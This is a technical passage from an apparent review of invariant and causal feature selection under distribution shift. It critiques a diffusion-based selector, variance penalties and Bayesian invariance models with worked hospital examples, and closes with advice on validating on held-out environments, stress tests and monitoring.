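| Pooled ($\gamma = 1$) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 2.35 |
| Anchor regression, no limit on $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Risk factor alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The error grows with the penalty, because the analyst sees that the first symptom is unreliable and shifts weight to the second, which is about to fail. Causal regularization would return the pooled fit at every $\gamma$ here, because its penalty is zero when offsets of $+1$ and $-1$ give every predictor the same mean squared error in both training hospitals. But it too would shift some weight to the second symptom if one training hospital measured the first with more noise than the other, because the penalty would then fall only on the first symptom's coefficient. Oberst and colleagues similarly conclude that using a proxy gives no more protection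 than ordinary least squares in a direction the proxy misses.

No value of $\gamma$ fixes this, but the analyst can add the missing direction to the penalty. Rothenhäusler et al. point out that a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of each squared coefficient to the error, is optimal if the features in the new environment contain extra independent noise of up to a given variance. An offset of $t$ in one feature has the same effect on the error as extra noise with variance $t^2$. If the analyst suspects that the second symptom could be off by 3, she can add nine times its squared coefficient to the pooled objective. The weights on the two symptoms become 0.31 and 0.06, and the error in the new hospital falls from 1.80 to 0.53, about half the error from using the risk factor alone. If the second symptom is accurate after all, the penalty raises the error from 0.36 to 0.49.

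## Using invariance as a prior that an instability check can overrule

The penalties described so far act on a model's coefficients. An analyst can also treat whole feature sets softly. She gives each set a prior probability, which is higher if the set looks invariant, and then lets data on error and stability revise it:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{strength of the evidence}.$$

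The method doesn't rule out any set in advance. Even if it initially favours the risk factor alone, it can switch to the risk factor and symptom together if the pair predicts better and just as steadily. How easily it switches depends on how it measures instability and how much weight it gives to the data.

### A selector built on a diffusion model

Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, describe a method of this kind. It represents a feature set as a mask, a list with one weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, and works as follows:

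1. Build a pool of 500 candidate masks from random choices, the lasso, tree-based importance scores and similar rules. Features with a high invariance score, derived from ICP, enter the pool more often.
2. Train a diffusion model on the pool. The training adds noise to the masks, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. The network can then indicate how to change any mask to make it more typical of the pool. This serves as the prior, and it can reflect the fact that some features are useful only together.
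3. Fit a separate small predictor in each environment, and measure its loss $\ell_e(s)$ on held-out records when mask $s$ multiplies the inputs. The score to minimise is
$$U(s) = \bar\ell(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\ell_e(s)\big),$$
the mean loss plus $\lambda$ times the variance of the loss across environments. The default $\lambda$ is 0.1.
4. Start from a random mask and take 100 small steps. Each step combines a move towards the prior, a move towards a lower score and some random noise.
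5. Do this ten times, and note the $k$ features with the largest weights each time. The share of runs in which a feature makes this list is its inclusion frequency. The $k$ features with the highest frequencies form the final set.

An ordinary logistic or ridge regression on the pooled training data then uses the selected features.

### Results on 12 datasets

Malarkkan and colleagues compared the method with seven others. For classification, they report macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the classes (higher is better). For regression, they report mean squared error (lower is better).

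| Dataset | Measure | Lasso | ICP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | F1 | 0.680 | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| Ionosphere | F1 | 0.825 | 0.848 | 0.985 |
| Pima Indian | F1 | 0.655 | 0.680 | 0.712 |
| Spam Base | F1 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.915 |
| UCI Credit Card | F1 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
| Activity | F1 | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.984 |
| Boston Housing | Error | 18.06 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| OpenML-586 | Error | 12.40 | 11.22 | 10.37 |
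| OpenML-589 | Error | 8.70 | 7.73 | 7.18 |
| OpenML-637 | Error | 17.47 | 15.84 | 14.82 |
| OpenML-616 | Error | 13.54 | 12.39 | 11.70 |
| OpenML-618 | Error | 26.21 | 24.22 | 22.85 |

The new method came first on every dataset, and ICP came second. Its lead over ICP is 0.013 to 0.032 on four of the classification tasks, and its error is 6 to 8% lower on the regression tasks. The leads on Ionosphere and Activity are far larger, and the paper does not explain why. The table has no error bars.

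ICP's second place is surprising because ICP often returns no features, and here every method had to supply exactly $k$. The paper doesn't state $k$ or explain how ICP supplied that many. If the researchers ranked features by an invariance score and took the top $k$, their "ICP" was already a soft method. The difference between 0.712 and 0.725 on German Credit would then be weak evidence about hard selection.

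All eight methods rank in the same order on nine of the twelve datasets, and on the other three only two adjacent methods swap places. Rankings are rarely this consistent across unrelated datasets, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The evidence for greater stability is weaker than the evidence for accuracy. Malarkkan and colleagues report the standard deviation of performance across test environments for four datasets and four methods. The new method has the smallest standard deviation only on Activity. They write that it has the lowest variance on OpenML-637, but its standard deviation there is 2.08, compared with 2.06 for ICP and 2.07 for direct optimisation of the score.

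### What the method owes to its prior

To see which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Version | UCI Credit (F1) | Pima Indian (F1) | Boston Housing (error) | OpenML-618 (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.725 | 0.712 | 15.1 | 22.9 |
| Without ICP scores | 0.713 | 0.709 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Without diffusion prior | 0.643 | 0.680 | 36.3 | 24.1 |
| Without sampling | 0.691 | 0.695 | 29.8 | 24.5 |

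The method depends much more on the diffusion prior than on ICP. It stays competitive without ICP, but without the prior its error on Boston Housing is twice the lasso's. The prior comes from a pool that the lasso and other conventional selectors helped fill, so much of the method's accuracy may come from them rather than from the search for stability.

The UCI Credit figures call for caution because the full method scores 0.725 here but 0.762 in the main comparison. This unexplained gap of 0.037 is three times the apparent benefit of the ICP scores.

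### Whether wrong causal assumptions do harm

Malarkkan and colleagues claim that, because ICP only guides the search, "violations of ICP assumptions do not compromise the validity of the inference procedure". Their main experiments do not test this claim. They created the environments by splitting the data on chosen attributes or transforming groups of features, and they call these changes controlled covariate shifts. A transformation can alter how a recorded feature relates to the target, as when a clinic scores every symptom too high. But they describe no environment in which the target's own mechanism changes or a hidden confounder shifts.

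The appendix adds no such experiment. It varies the settings and reports the ablation above. It also notes that wrong invariance signals may make sampling less efficient, and that stability estimates may be too optimistic if the environments miss the relevant shifts.

Leaving out the ICP scores shows how the method performs without causal guidance, but not how it performs when that guidance is misleading. Testing that would mean assigning a high invariance score to a feature known to be unstable and seeing whether the instability check removes it.

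One ablation result counts against the claim. On OpenML-618, the ICP guidance raised the error from 20.3 to 22.9, although it reduced the standard deviation across environments from 1.73 to 1.13. Computing the method's own score from these test results with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 20.6 without the guidance and 23.0 with it. The check should therefore have overruled the prior in favor of the features chosen without ICP, but it did not.

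### How much evidence it takes to overrule the prior

A possible reason is that the method gives the data very little weight. Its target distribution is

$$p(s \mid \text{data}) \propto p(s)\, e^{-U(s)},$$

where $U$ is an average loss. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation every patient adds evidence, so enough data will overwhelm any prior that leaves a set possible. Here the evidence does not grow with the number of patients. Malarkkan and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the result is not a Bayesian posterior derived from a likelihood.

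In the earlier model, the risk factor alone has an error of 1 and the pair has an error of 0.5 in every training hospital. If the prior favours the risk factor alone by 20 to 1, the formula above changes the odds to $20/e^{0.5}$, or about 12 to 1, however many patients the analyst has. With a normal likelihood, each patient would multiply the odds in favour of the pair by $\sqrt{2}$ on average, so about nine patients would outweigh the prior. The limit on the change is even tighter for a yes-or-no outcome, where going from coin-flip predictions, with a log loss of 0.69, to perfect ones only doubles the odds.

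The sampling procedure adds a further complication. Each step has the form

$$s \leftarrow s + \eta\big(\nabla \log p(s) + \beta\,\nabla \log p(\text{data}\mid s)\big) + \text{noise},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and the default $\beta$ is 0.5. The researchers normalise the two gradients before adding them. If this gives them equal length, the prior always pulls twice as hard as the data, and where they point in opposite directions the data cannot win however bad the errors are. That would contradict the paper's description of the stability score as "the primary arbiter" of which features matter.

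### Two faults in the loss-variance check

The check has problems of its own, which would remain if the data had more weight.

It fits a separate predictor in each environment, so it can't detect a feature whose meaning changes. Suppose the symptom is $X_2 = Y + \eta$ in one hospital and $X_2 = -Y + \eta$ in the other, where $Y$ has variance 2 and the noise $\eta$ has variance 1. The best slope for predicting the disease from the symptom is $+\tfrac23$ in the first hospital and $-\tfrac23$ in the second, and the loss is

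$$2 - \frac{2^2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

in both. The variance of the loss is zero. The true cause, with a loss of 1 in both hospitals, therefore scores worse at every $\lambda$.

A doctor who took the first hospital's predictor to the second would see an error of

$$\big(1+\tfrac23\big)^2 \times 2 + \big(\tfrac23\big)^2 \times 1 = 6.$$

The selected feature is also useless in the method's final step, a regression on the pooled data. The two relationships cancel there, so the symptom gets a slope of zero and the regression has an error of 2, twice the error of a regression on the true cause.

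The other fault is that the check penalises a stable relationship if some environments are noisier than others. Let $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ in two hospitals. In the first, the risk factor has variance 4 and the noise variance 1, and in the second these are reversed. The slope is 1 in both, but the losses are 1 and 4. An unrelated feature has a loss of 5 in both hospitals. The two scores are

$$2.5 + 2.25\lambda \quad\text{for the cause}, \qquad 5 \quad\text{for the unrelated feature},$$

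so the unrelated feature wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.11.

That threshold is well above the default of 0.1, but it depends on the units. If the hospitals record severity on a scale with numbers four times as large, the losses become 16 and 64 for the cause and 80 and 80 for the unrelated feature. The threshold falls to 0.07, so the unrelated feature scores better at the default setting. For log losses, which are usually below 1, the same default hardly penalises differences between environments. A set with losses of 0.4 and 0.6 scores 0.501, which is better than a set with a loss of 0.502 in both environments.

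The variance penalty comes from VREx, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) introduced. VREx evaluates one shared predictor in all environments, so it handles a reversed symptom correctly. But the paper proves that, as the penalty grows, the objective becomes infinite for any predictor with unequal training losses. In the example with unequal noise, a strong enough penalty would therefore reject the causal predictor and accept one that predicts the average for everyone. In *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues write that VREx lacks theoretical verification, and propose a slightly different penalty with a rule for choosing its strength.

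### Carrying predictors from one environment to another

Fitting a predictor in one hospital and testing it in another removes both faults. *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (2021) turns this idea into a training objective that scores a representation by how well a predictor fitted in one environment performs on mixtures of the others.

For feature selection, the useful quantity is the excess loss, which is how much worse the imported predictor does than one fitted locally. For linear models with centred variables, it is

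$$R_b(\beta_a) - R_b(\beta_b) = (\beta_a-\beta_b)^\top \Sigma_b\, (\beta_a-\beta_b),$$

where $\beta_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the coefficients fitted in hospitals $a$ and $b$, $R_b$ is the loss in hospital $b$, and $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance matrix of its features. Carrying predictors across is therefore the same as comparing coefficients, with each difference weighted by its effect on predictions. Noise in the target cancels out.

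| Feature | Local losses | Losses of imported predictors | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed symptom | 0.67 and 0.67 | 6 and 6 | 5.33 |
| Cause in the same hospitals | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Cause with unequal noise | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated feature in the same hospitals | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 |

If the analyst adds $\lambda$ times the average excess to the mean local loss, the true cause ranks above the reversed symptom for any $\lambda$ above 0.0625 and above the unrelated feature at every $\lambda$. Rescaling the target does not change the ranking, because the excess has the same units as the loss.

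In small samples, errors in the estimated coefficients add a spurious excess to the loss of an imported predictor. With ten features, 100 patients and a noise variance of 1, they add about 0.1. The analyst should subtract this amount, or compare the excess with what she gets by randomly splitting one hospital's patients. She should also compute the excess for whole feature sets, since an unstable feature can change a stable one's coefficient.

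### A Bayesian model of invariance

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, give invariance a proper likelihood. They start with a prior $P(S)$ over feature sets, which in their experiments is uniform, sometimes with a cap on the size of the set. The posterior is

$$P(S \mid \text{data}) \propto P(S) \prod_e \prod_i \frac{g(y_{ei}\mid x_{ei}^S)}{p_e(y_{ei}\mid x_{ei}^S)}.$$

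The numerator is the probability of patient $i$'s outcome under one relationship fitted to all environments. The denominator is the probability of the same outcome under the relationship in that patient's own environment $e$. If the set is invariant, the two relationships are the same and the ratio is 1. If not, the pooled relationship fits worse, and each additional patient lowers the set's probability on average.

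For linear models with normal noise and environments of equal size, the average contribution per patient to the logarithm of the product is

$$-\tfrac12\Big(\log \sigma^2_{\text{pooled}} - \text{average of } \log\sigma^2_e\Big),$$

where the $\sigma^2$ are residual variances. The reversed symptom has a pooled variance of 2 and local variances of 0.67, so each patient contributes $-0.55$. Twenty patients are enough to reduce its odds against the true cause by a factor of about 59,000. The model therefore catches the fault that the loss-variance check misses.

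But it is even stricter about unequal noise. The cause with residual variances of 1 and 4 loses 0.11 per patient, while the unrelated feature loses nothing, because the target has the same distribution in both hospitals. With 100 patients in each, the odds favour the unrelated feature by about five billion to one. This follows from the model's definition, because it compares whole distributions, as ICP does. The likelihood measures only invariance, so a useless feature set can get the highest possible score.

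### When several sets are invariant, or none is

Wu and colleagues show in a simulation how a new environment can resolve uncertainty about which features are invariant. A feature $X_1$ causes the target, which causes $X_2$. In the first two environments, the target affects $X_2$ in the same way, and the posterior probability is split between $X_1$ alone and $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. Adding a third environment, where the target affects $X_2$ differently, shifts the probability to $X_1$ alone.

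With a uniform prior, small invariant sets also tend to receive more of the probability, because a larger set gives each local fit more parameters to adapt to its own sample. A standard result on likelihood ratios implies that, in large samples, each extra feature lowers the expected log ratio by $(E-1)/2$, where $E$ is the number of environments. This is a factor of 0.61 with two environments and 0.01 with ten. An analyst who wants accurate predictions will have to account for prediction error separately.

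If no set is invariant, ICP returns nothing, whereas the Bayesian model still assigns probabilities that sum to 1. With enough data, it gives nearly all the probability to the set closest to invariant. Wu and colleagues prove this in general and present it as an advantage, but that set can be a poor choice.

The earlier example with slopes of 1.00 and 1.05 and 100,000 patients per hospital shows the danger. In the Bayesian model, the feature loses 0.00031 per patient, while the empty set loses only 0.00016 because its variances, 2.00 and 2.10, are relatively close. Over 200,000 patients the difference is about 31, which favors the empty set by more than a trillion to one, even though its error is 2.05 and the feature's is almost exactly 1. The posterior is this lopsided because it depends on which set violates invariance less, although both violations are tiny. A score that adds the excess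 loss to the mean loss would easily favor the feature, since its excess is only 0.0025.

The analyst should therefore look at the loss per patient as well as the posterior. A loss per patient near zero means the set is nearly invariant, however low its posterior probability.

### Inclusion probabilities for many features

The exact calculation covers every subset of features, so Wu and colleagues also offer an approximation that treats features as independent and gives each its own inclusion probability. In simulations with 450 features and up to 40 environments, the approximation recovered the exact invariant set more often as the number of environments grew. The other methods mostly failed because they first had to shorten the list of features, which often removed some of the right ones.

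They also applied it to the yeast data, now with 262 unaltered samples and 1,479 samples that each lack a different gene. They merged all the altered samples into one environment, since a relationship cannot be estimated from a single sample. The method had the highest precision of those compared and made 371 correct predictions, while ICP with a shortened list made 67. A prediction was correct if deleting the selected gene changed the target gene.

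Treating features as independent loses information about which ones can replace each other. In the example with tar, cigarettes and age, the invariant sets are tar with age, cigarettes with age, and all three. If each set has a probability of one third, age has an inclusion probability of 1, while tar and cigarettes each have $\tfrac23$. A threshold of 0.7 would leave only age, the same poor model as ICP's intersection. The diffusion-based selector also reduces its samples to inclusion frequencies, so it can fail in the same way.

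### Comparing coefficients in one hierarchical model

In *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025) avoid searching over subsets by fitting one regression with all the features. Each coefficient can vary between environments around a common mean, and a pooling factor measures how closely the model draws the environments' coefficients together. A feature counts as invariant if its pooling factor is close to 1 and its effect is credibly different from zero.

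In a simulation of how long buses wait at stops, the true causes were the numbers of passengers getting on and off. With 500 observations per stop, the method found both, while ICP found only the number getting on. With 100 observations, both methods found only the number getting on. In the data on American pupils, the method selected test scores and the father's education, as ICP did, and also low family income.

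A pooling factor near 1 can result from scarce data as well as from equal coefficients, because the model pulls uncertain coefficients towards their common mean. Requiring a non-zero effect gives some protection, since scarce data are rarely enough to distinguish an effect from zero.

The method also tests each coefficient with all the other features in the model. Suppose the symptom responds to the disease in one hospital but not in the other. The risk factor's coefficient is then 0.5 in the first hospital and 1 in the second, while the symptom's is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. Both vary, so with enough data the method selects no features, even though a model using only the risk factor is invariant. Madaleno and colleagues report empty results for three of ten yeast genes, though it is unclear from their data whether this was the reason.

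### Stable hidden states instead of stable features

A diagnosis may have no invariant set of features. In *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) assume instead that certain hidden states are more common in some environments than in others, but that each state produces the features and the target in the same way everywhere. Their method learns a representation rather than selecting features. To make a prediction, it weights each training environment by how plausible that environment is for the new observation.

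In the earlier example of a diagnostic sign, a patient with the sign has a 90% chance of disease in the first clinic and a 50% chance in the second. The sign appears in 50% of patients at the first clinic and 18% at the second. If the clinics are equally large, a patient with the sign has a 74% chance of coming from the first. Weighting the two disease rates by the chance of coming from each clinic gives a prediction of 79%, while a plain average would give 70%. In a new clinic with few ill patients, 79% would still be far too high. Slavutsky and colleagues accept that the best prediction for an unseen environment generally cannot be achieved, and aim for the best average across environments. In their tests, which included predicting sepsis in intensive care, the method outperformed earlier approaches.

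### Evidence about stability comes from hospitals, not patients

When a symptom behaves the same way in all the training hospitals, better likelihoods do not help predict whether another hospital will record it differently. Even a million more patients from the training hospitals would add little information about that.

The analyst can instead put her prior on that event. Let $q$ be the probability that the symptom's link to the disease breaks in the new hospital. In the model with errors of 0.5 for the pair and 1 for the risk factor alone, the pair's error rises to 1.5 if the link vanishes and 3.5 if it reverses. Keeping the symptom has the lower expected error if

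$$0.5(1-q) + 1.5q < 1, \quad\text{so } q < \tfrac12,$$

when the link would vanish, and if $q < \tfrac16$ when it would reverse.

Suppose she starts by considering every reversal rate for such links equally likely and treats the new hospital as a random draw from the same population as the old ones. After $m$ hospitals without a reversal, the probability of one in the next is $1/(m+2)$. This is 20% after three hospitals, so she should drop the symptom, but 12.5% after six, so she should keep it. A doctor who knows that the new hospital is about to change its record system can justifiably use a higher $q$, regardless of the training data.

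## Validating the choice on environments held out from training

An analyst with data from several hospitals can compare hard selection, soft use of invariance, and use of all features before choosing one. She leaves out one hospital, trains a model with each method on the others, and checks which model predicts best at the hospital she left out.

### The procedure

1. Set aside one hospital with all its patients.
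2. Using only the other hospitals, repeat every step that depends on data (feature selection, tuning and fitting) for each of the three approaches.
3. Measure each model's error at the hospital set aside. Do the same for a constant predictor, which gives every patient the average outcome of the other hospitals.
4. Repeat until every hospital has been the one set aside.
5. For each approach, report the mean error over the hospitals, the error at the worst hospital and the shift gap, with intervals.

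To choose the strength of a penalty in step 2, the analyst needs a second loop that leaves out each remaining hospital in turn. Fitting a model with a penalty on differences between hospitals takes at least two hospitals, and each loop holds out one more, so the full procedure needs at least four.

*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) recommends holding out whole environments and questions whether a model is useful if it does not clearly beat a simple baseline on them. Some models fail this test. Gu and colleagues trained on two periods of stock returns, tuned on a third and tested on four others. For one of the two stocks they predicted, every method except their own had a negative $R^2$ in the worst period, meaning its squared error was larger than that of always predicting the average.

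### A worked example with four hospitals

Take the model with a risk factor, a disease and a symptom. The symptom responds to the disease in three hospitals ($s=1$) but not in the fourth ($s=0$). With unlimited patients, the mean squared errors are:

| Approach | New patients, same four hospitals | Mean over held-out hospitals | Worst held-out hospital | Mean rise from training to held-out hospital |
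|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Hard: risk factor alone, from an expert's list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hard: best set that passes an invariance test | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Soft: halfway between the risk factor alone and all features | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| All features | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.09 |

The analyst must repeat the selection each time she holds out a hospital, because a selection made on all four uses information that she won't have about the next hospital. If she runs the invariance test once on all four, it rejects the symptom, and the estimated error is 1 at every hospital. But when the fourth hospital is left out, the other three are identical, so the symptom passes the test and the error at the fourth is 1.5.

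The model using all features has the lowest mean error, and the one using the expert's list has the lowest worst-case error. If the analyst can accept an error of up to 1.2 at any one hospital, the halfway model is the best choice.

Four hospitals are too few to establish which feature set predicts better at new hospitals, however many patients each has. The error with all features is on average 0.21 lower than with the risk factor alone, but a 95% interval based on the four differences runs from about 0.96 lower to 0.54 higher. This interval is approximate because the training sets overlap. Nastl and Hardt report Clopper–Pearson intervals, which reflect the number of records within a domain. For an accuracy of 86% among 10,000 patients at one hospital, such an interval extends about 0.7 percentage points either way, but it doesn't account for differences between hospitals.

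### Why the shift gap alone misleads

Suppose 80% of patients in the training hospitals stay healthy, and 78% in the new one. A constant predictor that predicts every patient will stay healthy has a shift gap of $-2$ points. A model that is right for 90% of patients in training and 86% in the new hospital has a gap of $-4$. The constant predictor is better by this measure, but it is 8 points less accurate in the new hospital. The causal features' smaller gap for death in hospital arose in the same way. Similarly, the constant predictor and the risk factor alone both have a rise of zero in the table above, although one has twice the error of the other.

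Any measure of reliability can mislead in this way if it ignores accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, chose among versions of an image classifier saved before and during training. In 94.4% of runs on one benchmark, the version whose probabilities best matched observed frequencies in the training domains was the one saved before training began. Its accuracy in the new domain averaged 2.55%. They therefore consider only versions whose accuracy in the training domains is within half a percentage point of the best, and choose the most reliable of those. The analyst can likewise use the shift gap to choose between models with nearly equal error at the held-out hospitals.

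### Tuning on the training environments

Tuning on new patients from the training hospitals favours the pooled fit, which has the lowest error for that mix of hospitals. In the example, the model using all features has an error 0.29 lower on such patients than the model using the risk factor alone. Leaving out whole hospitals reduces this gap to 0.21 and reveals the error of 1.5. Tuning by held-out instability has the opposite fault, a bias against the pooled fit. Kania and Wit prove that cross-validation is enough to attain their method's error bounds, but the analyst still has to decide which shifts those bounds should cover.

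Leaving data out can also introduce a bias. If the held-out hospital has the highest disease rate, the remaining hospitals have a lower average rate than the full set, and a heavily penalised model's predictions stay close to that lower average. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) reports that this effect can bias tuning against stronger penalties. Measuring how well the model ranks patients by risk within each hospital avoids part of the problem, because a constant offset does not change that ranking.

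### How model selection changed the ranking

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed in 2020 that a comparison of methods can depend on how the researchers choose the settings. They trained 45,900 neural networks and selected among them in three ways. The accuracies in new domains, in per cent, were:

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits: ordinary training | Coloured digits: IRM | Seven datasets: ordinary training | Seven datasets: IRM |
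|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM trails ordinary training by a point on average when both are tuned on the training domains, but leads slightly when both are tuned on the test domain. The lead comes almost entirely from the coloured digits dataset. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain and ordinary training on the training domains would report an 18-point advantage for IRM on that dataset.

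Tuning on the test domain is cheating because it uses labels that the analyst will not have when she deploys the model. It also favors settings that scored well by chance. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent random error of one point, the best of them will look about 1.9 points better than it is. If she has labelled patients from the new hospital, she can tune on some of them, provided she measures the final error on others. She could also train on them, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out.

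Validating on a left-out training domain worked worse than ordinary validation in their study. The gap was largest on the coloured digits, probably because that dataset has only three domains. With one reserved for the final test and another left out for tuning, each model trained on a single domain, which contains no information about what varies between domains.

### Whether held-out environments pick better models

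*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* gives a more favourable example, in which classifiers had to tell from brain recordings which of four movements a person was imagining. The researchers trained 120 classifiers on five people and tested them on four others. Leaving out one of these five training people at a time ranked the classifiers slightly better than random splits did and overstated their accuracy less.

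Recent results are less encouraging. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tuned models on image and text data using a score based on their mean and minimum performance over left-out training domains. This had no consistent advantage over pooled validation, though Zaveri cautions that the experiments do not establish a general failure. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), tuned models beat the default settings in 59% and 58% of cases at the two milder levels of shift, but in 49% at the hardest.

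Validation data from the new domain is more useful, but it doesn't fully solve the problem either. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) reports that validation data resembling the test data matters for conventional neural networks when the training set is large. Pretrained tabular models could use the same examples directly, but their accuracy under shift still began to fall on all three datasets as the amount of ordinary training data grew.

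Liu and colleagues prove that no selection rule based only on the training domains can always pick the most accurate model. Suppose two models make opposite predictions for one kind of patient, and the next hospital has only patients of that kind. Which model is more accurate there depends on whether those patients are all ill or all healthy. The training data are the same in both cases, so the rule picks the same model in both and is wrong in one. Any selection rule therefore depends on an assumption about how the next hospital resembles the training hospitals. Holding out whole hospitals for validation assumes that the next one comes from the same population of hospitals.

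### What held-out environments cannot show

Even under that assumption, a few hospitals give a poor estimate of the worst case. If one hospital in ten records the symptom in reverse, there is a 59% chance that five hospitals chosen at random will include none that do. The analyst would need 29 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one. The next shift may also be one that none of the old hospitals experienced, such as a new treatment.

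A bad result is also hard to interpret. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* lists three explanations for a model that fails in a held-out environment: it uses the wrong variables, an important variable is unmeasured, or the environment acts directly on the target. The analyst can correct the choice of variables, but she generally cannot fix the other two problems with the same data.

Averages can hide failures within a hospital as well. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies subsets of standard test sets on which models with higher accuracy in the training domain did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. The analyst should therefore also report errors for groups such as older patients or those from one ward.

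### Stress tests

A stress test deliberately changes one feature's link to the target and measures the error again. For the models trained on all four hospitals in the example, changing the symptom's response gives:

| Symptom's response to the disease | Risk factor alone | Halfway | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
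| −1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.53 |

The model with all features does worse than the model with only the risk factor once the response falls below about 0.25. The analyst can then ask a doctor whether the response could plausibly fall by three quarters, which is easier to answer than whether the symptom is invariant.

With real records, she can remove the link by shuffling the symptom scores among patients. This is a harsher test than a response of zero, because the scores keep their full spread. In a hospital where the response was 1, shuffling raises the all-features model's error to 1.53.

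The analyst can also resample the records. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) describes a tool that does this for training sets to control how often a label and an attribute agree. For a test set of 1,000 patients in which cough and disease agree 90% of the time, she could draw 450 ill patients with a cough, 50 ill patients without one, 50 healthy patients with a cough and 450 healthy patients without one. Swapping the 450s and the 50s gives 10% agreement. Every record is real, but ill patients without a cough may differ from those with one in other ways, so resampling can change more than the link between cough and disease.

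A stress test has to be strong enough to harm the performance of a model that relies on the feature. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks fail this requirement. The warning sign is that models with higher accuracy in the training domain are also more accurate in the new one. In the table, the models keep their original order at a response of 0.5 and reverse it at 0. The abstract of the paper's conference version suggests looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Hospital records from before and after one could provide a test without simulation.

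### What to monitor after deployment

Ploddi and colleagues list changes in coding definitions, in the population and in behaviour as causes of declining performance in clinical models. The analyst can watch for them in several ways:

- Track each feature's distribution, its share of missing values and its correlations with the other features. These need no outcomes, so they give the earliest warning.
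- Keep a log of new equipment, coding rules and treatments, because a change in a feature's link to the disease may leave the features themselves looking normal.
- Once outcomes arrive, compare predicted with observed risks, and compare the model's error with that of the constant predictor and the rejected alternatives. If errors are normally distributed, 50 outcomes give the mean squared error a standard error of about 20%, enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1.5.
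- Record which patients received treatment because of a prediction. If the treatment works, they stay well and the prediction looks wrong.

### Choosing by the expected shift

Jiang and Teney trained a selector to choose among five training algorithms based on a dataset's characteristics, including the type and size of its shifts. Using the selector's choices gave significantly lower error than using any one algorithm on every dataset. None of the five was an invariance method, so the recommendations below rest on the calculations and comparisons in the earlier sections.

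| What the analyst knows about the shift | Method it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of patients will change | All features | The links to the disease stay the same, so dropping a feature only loses information |
| The new hospital will differ as the training hospitals differ from each other, perhaps somewhat more | All features with a penalty on instability | The training data show which directions vary, and the penalty covers shifts up to a chosen size |
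| One known feature will change its meaning, for example with a new record system | Drop or heavily penalise that feature and keep the rest | The training data may contain no sign of the change, and the other features are unaffected |
| The causes of the disease will change their effects, but its symptoms will not | All features, including symptoms | A stable symptom follows the disease however it arises |
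| An unmeasured cause will shift | All features, plus stable proxies and hospital averages | These partly reveal the unmeasured cause |
| Features may shift without limit, but the disease mechanism will not, and the training hospitals disturbed every unstable feature | Hard selection of an invariant set | These conditions come closest to those of the worst-case guarantee |
| Nothing, and there is only one training hospital | All features, with stress tests and early collection of outcomes | One hospital gives no evidence about which links are stable |
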